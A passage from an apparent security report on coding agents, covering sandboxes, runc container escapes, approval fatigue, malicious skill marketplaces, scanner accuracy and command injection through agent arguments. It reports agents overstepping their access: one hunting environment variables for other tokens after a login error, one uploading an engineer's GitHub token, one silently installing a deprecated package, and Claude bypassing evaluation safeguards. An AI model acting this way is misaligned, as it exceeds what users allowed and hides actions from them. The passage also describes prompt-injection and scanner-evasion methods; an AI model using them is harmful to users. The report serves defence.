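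*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested defences for coding agents that an attacker has already taken over. In eight of its 74 attacks, the agent planted a file that the developer later used. A sandbox around the agent's commands stopped none of the eight, because the agent was allowed to write in the folder and the harm happened outside the sandbox, when the developer used the file. The paper's own system held the agent's attempts to write an editor task and an agent hook until a person had reviewed them.

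A sandbox can also make these files read-only. Ordinary tasks seldom change them, so this would add few prompts. But no list of such files is complete, because a tampered test or build script is just as dangerous if the developer runs it in a normal terminal. The developer should either read the changes first or run the project's code in the sandbox too. This matters more in Claude Code's auto-allow mode, where sandboxed commands can change project files without a prompt, even if the same edit through the built-in file tools would need approval.

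The programs that load these files can also handle them more safely. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's changes, and a hook in its settings file ran as soon as Claude Code started. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

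The user's answer still matters, because worms have already spread through agent settings files. A project's settings can also weaken the sandbox. Claude Code merges the lists of writable folders from personal, project and company settings, so a settings file in the repository can make folders outside the repository writable.

Injected instructions can persist just as code can if they reach an agent's memory files or standing instructions, which the agent reloads at the start of each session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow and thinks automatic checks of these files at startup will have to become more common.

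### A kernel shared with the host

Containers use the host's kernel, so a mistake in setting one up can expose the whole machine. On 5 November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers, disclosed three high-severity flaws on the Openwall (2025) mailing list. Each could let an attacker break out of a container completely.

Linux presents many of the kernel's settings as files in the `/proc` folder. A process in a container that can write to some of these files can change or crash the host. runc normally blocks such writes, but all three flaws made it possible to bypass the block. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of them to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

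According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), an attacker needs a container that starts with custom mounts, which control what appears where in its file tree, to exploit these flaws. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image, can set such mounts, so an agent that builds a stranger's project may start a container with mounts the stranger chose.

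Updates fixing these three runc flaws were available when the flaws became public, but machines without the updates remain exposed. OODA Loop's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* mentioned no reports of attacks. Untrusted code is safer in a microVM such as a Docker sandbox, where an escape through runc would reach the virtual machine's kernel rather than the user's.

### Secrets that enter with the job

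Secrets that the host passes into a sandbox as environment variables can leak even without an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and, instead of asking the user, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another incident from the company's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents to agents being overeager to finish their tasks.

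The host can start the sandbox with an empty environment and add only the variables the task needs. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a narrower token for that session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. A broker can hold the credentials for many outside services, but some programs, such as many database tests, need to hold a password themselves. The team can give those tests a separate database of invented data, so that a stolen password is of little use.

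### Why people loosen their sandboxes or do without

Narrow sandbox rules interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Users therefore exempt some commands from the sandbox, as many do with Docker, and those commands run with the user's full access.

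*SideKernel* includes a survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38%) used a sandbox, seven (10%) had stopped using one and 35 (51%) had never tried one. Among the 33 who had used one, eight reported difficulty with networking, eight with having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven with slow or awkward file sharing. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

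Inconvenience explains only part of this. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort. The survey is small and came from a team building a sandbox meant to be easier to use. Still, it suggests that turning a sandbox on by default would reach more people than improving one that users have to find for themselves. The default rules also need to be good. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that letting commands run in a sandbox without asking the user is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

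### Approval prompts that people don't read

Without a sandbox, users depend on approval prompts, and they approve almost all of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that some users turn prompts off entirely because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

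In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Careful code review can miss a command that reads a secret, because the command may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The most likely explanation is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and give their agents more freedom, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will change the habit.

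Many tools offer to remember an approval, so one given out of fatigue becomes a lasting permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. The security company UpGuard, which studied 18,470 Claude settings files from public GitHub repositories, explains that a remembered rule has to be broad enough to match similar commands. Claude may therefore suggest a rule that lets `python` run any script. Such a rule can also undermine the sandbox, because it applies when Claude Code retries a command outside it.

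*Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a stated boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants chose this limited permission 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" in ordinary prompts, where it gave unrestricted use of the tool. They would therefore see fewer prompts later without having approved everything. With 16 participants and nine tasks, the study can't show whether people would keep doing this in daily work.

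The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode also makes mistakes. In tests Anthropic published at the feature's launch, this reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data and about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Auto mode also suspends broad rules, such as the one for `python`, so that the commands they cover reach the reviewer. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it.

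### What to rely on a sandbox for

A well-configured sandbox reliably enforces rules that don't require judging intent. A program can't read a file that is missing from its container or send anything out without a network connection, no matter who gave the instruction.

A sandbox allows any action within its limits, whether or not the user wants it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) examined agents that write programs to call their MCP tools. Several attacks succeeded without escaping the sandbox, because the attacker got the agent to write harmful code that stayed within its limits. A hijacked agent can also damage a project folder that it is allowed to edit. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions, and a backup outside the sandbox lets them restore files that the agent still damages.

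The AI laboratories have also tightened network access for their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show its safeguards are reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and warns against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

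Most users can't disconnect their agents this way, because the agents' work is to send messages, merge code or update records. These actions go through approved channels with the user's authority, so a broker needs to check each request against rules, and a person needs to approve the few that can't be undone. Plugins need a separate check before installation, because a sandbox lets their instructions into the agent's context like anything else the agent reads.

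## Malicious plugins and how well screening finds them

Some plugins are malicious from their first release, and marketplaces and users can screen plugins before running them. Researchers have tested the screening tools and audited skills to see how many are malicious. The share they found ranges from about one skill in 600 to one in eight, largely because the audits counted different things at different times.

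### How a malicious plugin reaches users

Many malicious plugins impersonate trusted brands. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and SkillsMP and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of these and used a template to impersonate different brands. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, list Spotify, DocuSign, LinkedIn and Apple Music among the impersonated brands. Neither marketplace vets what it lists, so a user who finds a DocuSign skill there can't assume that DocuSign wrote it. Removing a skill may not help for long, because Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts.

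Sometimes the agent chooses which package to install. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports research by the security vendor Glow Labs on sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have recalled the package's name from its training data. These packages are abandoned, not malicious, but an attacker could exploit the same behavior by registering a name that models tend to get wrong. In one session, the agent looked up the package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. A host that installs only from an approved list would avoid both problems.

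An attacker can also copy a real project, including its working code and good documentation. The repository can even list respected developers as contributors when they never worked on it, because Git records whatever author name and email address a person enters. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the vendor Zenity found attackers who cloned skills and only later added code that steals credentials, which a check at publication can't catch.

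Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) advises users to check a plugin's developer, repository and reputation. These checks help against careless attackers, but careful ones can imitate all three. Popularity is also a weak signal, since attackers can inflate download counts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR built a harmless fake skill as a test and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

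Another common route is a fake installation step. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install some other program first. The skill may contain only text, with the malware hosted on an outside page. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two skills from May 2026 that posed as assistants for TradingView, a financial charting service. Both linked to a page whose setup instructions led the agent to install a program that steals data from Macs. The attacker could change that page without changing the published skill. A sandbox with an egress allowlist would have blocked the download unless the user had approved the address.

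### Harm done by code and harm done by instructions

Liu and colleagues found a skill named `math-calculator` whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The script is ordinary malware that does the same thing whenever it runs, and a sandbox without network access makes it useless.

A skill's instructions can do harm without any malware. Unit 42 describes `money-radar`, a skill that claimed to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges. It told the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links in that list. The advice looked independent, but the publisher could earn commission on it. Another skill led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to push up the price of a token. A sandbox can't recognise either as an attack, because the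 user may want the agent to read a list, give advice or make a payment.

Most malicious skills combine text and code, and much of the malicious text is there to start code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can persuade an agent to run code that a person would reject. Liu and colleagues identified 632 separate flaws in their 157 skills, and 532 of the flaws (84.2%) were in SKILL.md. Only 33.1% of all the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent or leak its context, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were of other kinds, such as commands to download and run a script.

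These shares also depend on how cases are classified. Guo and colleagues call prompt injection "nearly absent" from their 703 real cases, yet their example of it is a skill that demands a fake prerequisite, the method that 86.3% of those cases used. By their stricter count, only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. One of these added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that every later session would run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

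The vendor OX Security makes the strongest claim about malicious instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX analysed 542,207 software components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Among the skills that OX flagged, 26% contained injected or poisoned instructions and 0% ran code at installation or import. For flagged MCP servers, the shares were 22% and 16%. Installing a skill usually only copies files, so the 0% is not very surprising. Flagged skills could still contain malicious code, because the category excludes scripts that run when the agent uses the skill.

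A setup command that the agent runs after reading SKILL.md also seems to fall outside it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 82 malicious skills that were disguised as harmless, and classed 34 of them as malicious installers because they contained such a command.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an argument by the vendor Noma Security that the instructions in skills also make incidents harder to investigate. When an agent calls an MCP tool, the company can log the inputs and outputs. When an agent loads a skill, the log shows that the text entered the context, but linking a deleted file to one sentence of that text is guesswork.

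### Why the audits disagree

Several teams have audited skill marketplaces for malicious skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early audit by the vendor Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. The paper also includes ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 skills. *ClawdPwned* checked 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of AI security risks. For *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own detection tool on seven marketplaces and reviewed everything it flagged. Chen and colleagues' study of leaked credentials also included skills that deliberately stole them.

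| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (vendor), February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills Koi judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor), February 2026 | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub | Confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| The same audit | The same skills | At least one automatic critical flag | 534 (13.4%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Judged likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
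| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP | Suspicious behaviour in a test run, then confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | 17,022 on SkillsMP | Leaked credentials on purpose | 83 (0.49%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 on seven marketplaces | Flagged by the tool, then confirmed by reviewers | 400 (0.27%) |
| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |

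Koi and Snyk examined the same marketplace in the same month, and the gap between their results, 11.9% and 1.9%, is smaller than it looks. Snyk's team didn't have time to review every skill its tools had flagged, so its count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum. The tools flagged 13.4% of skills as critical, slightly more than Koi's share, but a flag is not a confirmed attack. The true figure for early February probably lies between 1.9% and 13.4%.

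Snyk also reported 1,467 skills with security issues, including risky but well-meant designs. Wang and colleagues cite all of them as "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number Snyk had confirmed as malicious.

The percentage also depends on the size of the marketplace. Koi later raised its count to 824 as ClawHub grew. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the vendor Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of ClawHub. Even if ClawHub had removed none of Koi's 824, they would have made up about 1.2% of the more than 67,000 public skills it had by the end of May.

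A few attackers can also change the count substantially. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, of which 100 remained after they removed duplicates. Snyk counts each republished copy separately, which makes sense for estimating how likely a user is to encounter one but overstates the variety of attacks.

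The audits that required the most evidence reported the lowest rates of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues used pattern matching and a language model to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with fake credentials for up to 60 seconds, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

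This method misses delayed attacks. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, the researchers found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. If the 1.9% holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, about 78 more skills were malicious, and the rate rises to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger were malicious too, the rate would be about 4%. The researchers don't claim that they were, but they call 157 a lower bound.

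On SkillsMP alone, Liu and colleagues confirmed that 136 of 73,193 skills (0.19%) were malicious. A month later, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 0.49% in a random sample from the same marketplace, even though they looked only for credential leaks. They ran each skill inside a real agent, which may have triggered behaviour that the other tests did not.

A cautious estimate for the large marketplaces is therefore one malicious skill in every 200 to 600, plus an unknown number of dormant ones. In early 2026, the rate on ClawHub was at least one in 50 and perhaps as high as one in eight. These rates don't measure a user's risk, which depends on which skills the user installs. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace.

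OX's study doesn't fit in the table because its percentages describe only the items it flagged, not all 542,207 components. It also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed. This figure most likely refers to flagged MCP servers, rather than skills or all flagged components, because Infosecurity Magazine gives it right after two others about MCP servers. If so, comparing versions would not have exposed most of these servers, because they had no earlier clean version.

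### Three ways to screen a plugin

Wang and colleagues describe a skill that looks like a tool for diagnosing connection problems but steals the user's AWS credentials in steps split across three files. SKILL.md asks the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a remote server.

**Static scanning** examines files without running them, using fixed rules or signatures of known malware. It is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can check why a rule fired. In this example, a static scanner may detect that one file mentions credentials and another sends data out, but many legitimate tools do both. Google's VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines with reputation data on websites. It is good at recognising malware that someone has already reported.

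**Model-based review** uses a language model to assess whether the files amount to an attack. The model can connect the three files and assess whether a diagnostic tool has any reason to upload credentials. It can also be misled by the cover story, or follow instructions that the attacker planted in the skill for the reviewer. It may also flag legitimate skills that install helpers or request tokens.

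**Running the plugin under observation** means starting it in a sandbox with fake credentials and recording which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. If a fake AWS key leaves the sandbox, that is strong evidence that the plugin is malicious, even if its text looks innocent. But the run only catches behaviour it triggers, and an attacker can make the plugin wait or act normally when it detects a test. This method also costs much more per plugin, and it may reveal little if the harm is biased advice.

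Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 were real. A language model wrote most of the others by planting attacks in ordinary skills, and the researchers kept a generated skill only if a sandbox test confirmed its attack. The table shows four of the 12 configurations.

| Scanner | Found, all 3,944 malicious skills | Found, the 703 real ones | False alarms, 4,000 benign skills |
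|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent), model-based | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |

VirusTotal did poorly on the generated attacks and well on the real ones because the real cases were so alike. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. The generated set covers many kinds of attack more evenly than real attackers do, so neither set predicts how well a scanner will catch future attacks. Attacks in instructions were harder to catch than attacks in code. Cisco's scanner with a model found 96.5% of the attacks in code and 83.1% of those in instructions, while Tencent's found 99.2% and 74.8%.

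False alarms matter a great deal because malicious skills are rare. A model-based scanner from the software company Sentry found the most malicious skills, catching 98.4% of them, but it also flagged 23.4% of the benign ones. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones, which is close to the rates in the larger audits, it would probably flag 29 or 30 of the malicious skills and about 2,300 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 80 would be right.

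VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub's final review cleared. At that rate, it would flag about 440 harmless skills in the marketplace of 10,000.

Wang and colleagues saw the same effect with their own tool. On a balanced test of 200 skills, 95% of its alarms were correct, but on 150,108 skills from the marketplaces this fell to 65% (400 of 620). The five rival tools in the balanced test found between 4% and 96% of the malicious skills, so a "security scanned" label is of little use unless the user knows which scanner was used.

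### Scanners that flag different skills

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the same 67,453 ClawHub skills: a static scanner, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the access it asks for. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

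Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, usually because they had broad access or described their tools poorly. It flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub called suspicious, but only 6.8% of the 206 it called malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills. No scanner flagged another 24.3% of them, which ClawHub judged malicious from other information, such as who had published the skill.

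These shares don't measure accuracy, because ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had access to the scanners' results. A scanner could therefore influence the verdict that later seemed to confirm it. Some of the 206 are also not malware in the usual sense. One openly helped users bypass websites' bot checks, which could harm the websites but not necessarily those users.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring intent separately from the damage a skill could do. It cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills would carry out a malicious action under some configuration. Their developers may have meant no harm, but an attacker could still exploit the skills. A marketplace that combines intent and potential damage into one score hides this difference. Users will also probably learn to ignore warnings if half of all skills carry them.

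### Disguised skills and the ones that got through

Most of the skills in the tests above were not written to fool these particular scanners. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they did and submitted them to eight scanners. With one kind of disguise, more than 90% got past every scanner. With a lighter one, more than 80% got past most of the static scanners, and 96% got past one that combined rules with a model. The researchers had the scanners' published rules to work from, as a real attacker would.

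The same team built a tool that runs skills in a sandbox and tracks where sensitive data goes. In a benchmark, it detected 97% of attacks with 2% false alarms. It also detected 87% of real malicious skills. Tracking data can catch disguised skills because a stolen key still has to leave the machine. These results come from the tool's own developers, and an attacker who studied the tool might find ways to make a skill behave well during the test.

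After the reports of February 2026, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan, but Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that users could still install. Two were the TradingView assistants. In mid-May, ClawHub listed one of them as passed and had no verdict on the other, although both used the same kind of fake setup step as more than 300 skills in the campaign Koi had exposed. Another skill contained a file too large for many scanners to process, and it was still available two months after the security company JFrog described it publicly in March. A marketplace can close the large-file gap by refusing any file it can't scan.

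OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five were examples, not a count of the malicious skills that remained. Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills, 230 of them on ClawHub, in three marketplaces that already had screening, though the marketplaces had not yet confirmed these findings.

### Browser extensions and package registries

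Older marketplaces have had similar trouble. Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of browser extensions secretly sending out user data. Koc and colleagues cite work showing that extensions that break a browser store's rules often stay available after discovery, and that many resemble ones the store has already examined. Researchers who studied 90,194 skills for Amazon's Alexa found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour after approval. Store review is still not dependable after years of experience, and agent marketplaces have the added problem that much of what they must review is prose.

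Package registries have had mixed results too. According to research that Liu and colleagues cite, 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI reached end users. Mirrors, which are copies of the registry on other servers, also kept offering some malicious packages after they were discovered. npm packages are easier to trace to an owner than MCP servers. OX could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. It also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where no outside person or scanner can check which code is running.

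Tools built to screen software packages don't work well on skills. Guo and colleagues tested GuardDog, a malicious-package scanner from the software company Datadog, and it caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign ones. Prompt injection detectors didn't work well either, and one flagged every skill in the test. Package scanners look for dangerous code and injection detectors look for manipulative text, but a skill is malicious when its text and code together do something its stated purpose doesn't call for.

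### What screening is good for

Screening works best against mass campaigns, in which attackers upload hundreds of near-identical skills that share a pattern scanners can recognise. Signature checks need so little computation that they can run on every upload and again when new malware becomes known. Based on evidence from Guo and colleagues, these checks would catch most of the malicious skills that have appeared so far. They would catch far fewer if attackers switched to stealing credentials through ordinary-looking scripts or giving biased advice.

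Screening can also direct human reviewers to suspicious skills. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that reads a skill's text before use and sends high-scoring skills to a person. Because it reads only the text, it misses attacks that are only in the bundled code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold any skill with a critical flag until someone has reviewed it. This works only if flags are fairly rare. Wang and colleagues' reviewers could read 620 flagged skills, but under this rule ClawHub would have had to review the 25,504 skills it labelled suspicious.

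A clean result means only that the scanner recognised nothing malicious. Users still need the sandbox and the broker for plugins that pass, so that a malicious plugin the scanner missed can reach few files and no keys. Marketplaces with tens of thousands of plugins must rely mostly on automated screening, but a company that uses a dozen can read every line of each one, run it with fake credentials, and check whether its stated purpose explains every address it contacts.

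## Flaws and hidden dependencies in well-meant plugins

A plugin from an honest author can pass every check for malice and still let an attacker in through a mistake in its code or an outdated library it loads. Li and colleagues measured both problems across all 48,682 skills on ClawHub. They scanned the skills automatically, checked 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and ran samples to see which flaws an attacker could reach through an agent.

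### How a web page reaches a plugin's code

An agent builds a plugin's input from whatever it has just read, so an attacker's text can reach the plugin's code. One ClawHub skill helps people read e-books. It sends excerpts to a language model, which writes a short Python function to find the chapters, and the skill runs that function with the user's full rights. An attacker can hide an instruction in a book, and the model may then write the attacker's code into the function. If the function fails, the skill sends the error back to the model and tries again up to three times, which gives the attacker more chances. The author could have limited the damage by running the function in a sandbox without access to keys or the network.

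More often, the weak point is a command line. An MCP server for Figma, a design program, downloaded designs over the web. When a download failed, the server tried again with curl, a command-line program for web requests. It put the design's web address into a text command and passed that to a shell. Part of the address was an identifier that the model supplied, perhaps from a web page or an email. According to OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, hidden instructions could lead an agent to call the tool with a value that the shell would run as a command. This is called command injection. The developers had put quotation marks around the address, but a shell still interprets some characters inside them. Version 0.6.3 fixed the flaw.

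### Flaws in the authors' own code

Li and colleagues searched for skills that pass text from the agent, without effective checks, to a function that runs commands or code. Their scan flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315. They later searched two JavaScript file types that the scan had skipped and confirmed 32 more, bringing the total to 347, or 0.7% of the skills on ClawHub. This is a minimum, because the scan covered only Python and JavaScript.

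The team then tested 22 flaws in authors' own code in a sandbox, using harmless commands and fake credentials. The test command worked in 21 cases. In the other, a database query's input check rejected the test value. The 22 flaws were not a random sample, and the test delivered the hostile text straight to the skill. The result shows that these flaws can be exploited once such text arrives, but not how often an agent would deliver it.

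In 81 of the flagged skills, SKILL.md tells the agent to pass text from the user or from outside content to the vulnerable script, which makes an injected command more likely to reach it. Of 264 confirmed skills that the team examined, 46% read a secret and use the network in the same code, so one injected command could steal a credential.

MCP servers have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported flaws in 45 servers. Command injections made up 27 of them, and an attacker could trigger 40 of the flaws when the model calls a tool and fills in its arguments. Maintainers who fixed a flaw took 37.3 days on average, and 4 of the 41 fixes the team examined left the server exploitable.

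*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) scanned 39,884 MCP server repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 380 repositories. It counted a flaw only if a prompt to a real agent produced a visible effect, so the true number is probably higher. In a separate test, the tool missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws. The tool itself had originally found the flaws in 67 of those servers, so its miss rate would be higher on unfamiliar ones.

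### When the agent's own shell runs the command

To see what an agent would pass on, Li and colleagues ran a random sample of 200 flagged skills, each with a live agent based on GPT-4o mini. The agent read outside content containing a harmless test command, for example in the field for a destination city. In some trials, the content also told the agent to copy the value unchanged.

The test command ran for 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, the agent had pasted the value into its own command line, and its shell ran the hidden command before the skill started. Manual review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills. The 48.5% rate therefore depends more on how the agent runs commands than on the skills, and fixing the skills would have prevented few of these attacks.

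The team repeated the 97 successful attacks, first with the same shell and then with a tool that starts a program directly with a list of arguments. The test command ran for 92 of the skills (94.8%) with the shell and 10 (10.3%) with the tool. All ten had a confirmed flaw in their own code, and they make up 5.0% of the original 200. In another 18 skills, the value reached the risky function, but a missing library stopped the script, so the 5.0% could be higher on a machine with the missing libraries installed.

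The model provided some protection, but not reliably. In a pilot with 18 skills, it rewrote suspicious place names as ordinary ones but copied web addresses and dates unchanged. An explicit instruction in the content could override the rewriting. The stronger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code but not those that looked like ordinary arguments. Agents now use much newer models, so the 48.5% may not apply to them, but a shell will still run a command hidden in a line, whichever model wrote the line.

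### Passing arguments as a list

A harmless example shows the difference between a shell string and a list. A travel skill uses the standard `mkdir` command to create a folder for each destination, and the user is going to New York.

| How the host runs the command | What `mkdir` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell string: `mkdir New York` | Two arguments, `New` and `York` | Two folders |
| List: `["mkdir", "New York"]` | One argument, `New York` | One folder |

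A shell reads the whole line and gives certain characters a meaning. A space separates arguments, and other characters can start a second command. If the host passes the arguments as a list, they are already separate and no shell reads them, so a city name stays a single argument whatever characters it contains.

CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, wrote in a joint alert with the FBI that command injection has "long been preventable" by keeping user input separate from the command. In an agent, both the host and the plugin need to keep them separate. Li and colleagues advise hosts to run a skill's documented commands through a list-based tool, which protects users without changing the skills. The agent can keep its shell for other work, such as chaining commands. Plugin authors still have to fix any of their own scripts that build shell strings.

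Passing arguments as a list prevents the shell from misinterpreting a value, but the program that receives the value can still treat it as an option. Anthropic's Git server passed values from the agent directly to Git. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) explains that Git interpreted values that looked like options as options, which let an attacker overwrite files. The fixed version rejects values that start with a dash and checks that the value names something in the repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) describes the same mistake in a different Git server nine months later.

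The Open Source Security Foundation's guide for Python programmers, *CWE-78*, recommends the list form but warns that it will not stop every attack. Where Python has a built-in library function for a task, the guide recommends it over an outside command. The travel skill could create folders with Python's own function and start no other program.

Users who can't change a server's code have the weaker option of adding security warnings to tool descriptions and asking the model to reconsider each call. When Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded fell from 63.9% to 0.13%. All 792 test prompts were malicious, however, so the experiment didn't measure how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. When the model wasn't asked to reconsider, even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw cut the share to 12.8%, so part of the effect may come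 from the model becoming more cautious in general.

### Old versions in dependency lists

Skills also inherit flaws from the libraries they use. Of the 3,128 skills whose exact dependency versions Li and colleagues could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on at least one version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one such flaw was public before the author published the skill. It had typically been public for 676 days, and a fixed version almost always existed.

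Packages on npm show the opposite pattern, with most flaws found only after a project has started to use the library. Part of the difference comes from how the scanner handles packages that an author names without a version. It picks a version itself, which may not be the one the author used. If only versions that authors pinned are counted, the share that was vulnerable at publication falls to 57.1%.

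Many of the old versions come from authors who ran a Python command that lists every package installed on a machine and copied its whole output into their skill. Five of these authors account for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python package versions that authors had pinned exactly. One of them copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

Authors rarely fix these lists. Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws remained, and authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, even though 55% of the affected skills had released a new version in that time.

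### Whether dependency alerts are noise

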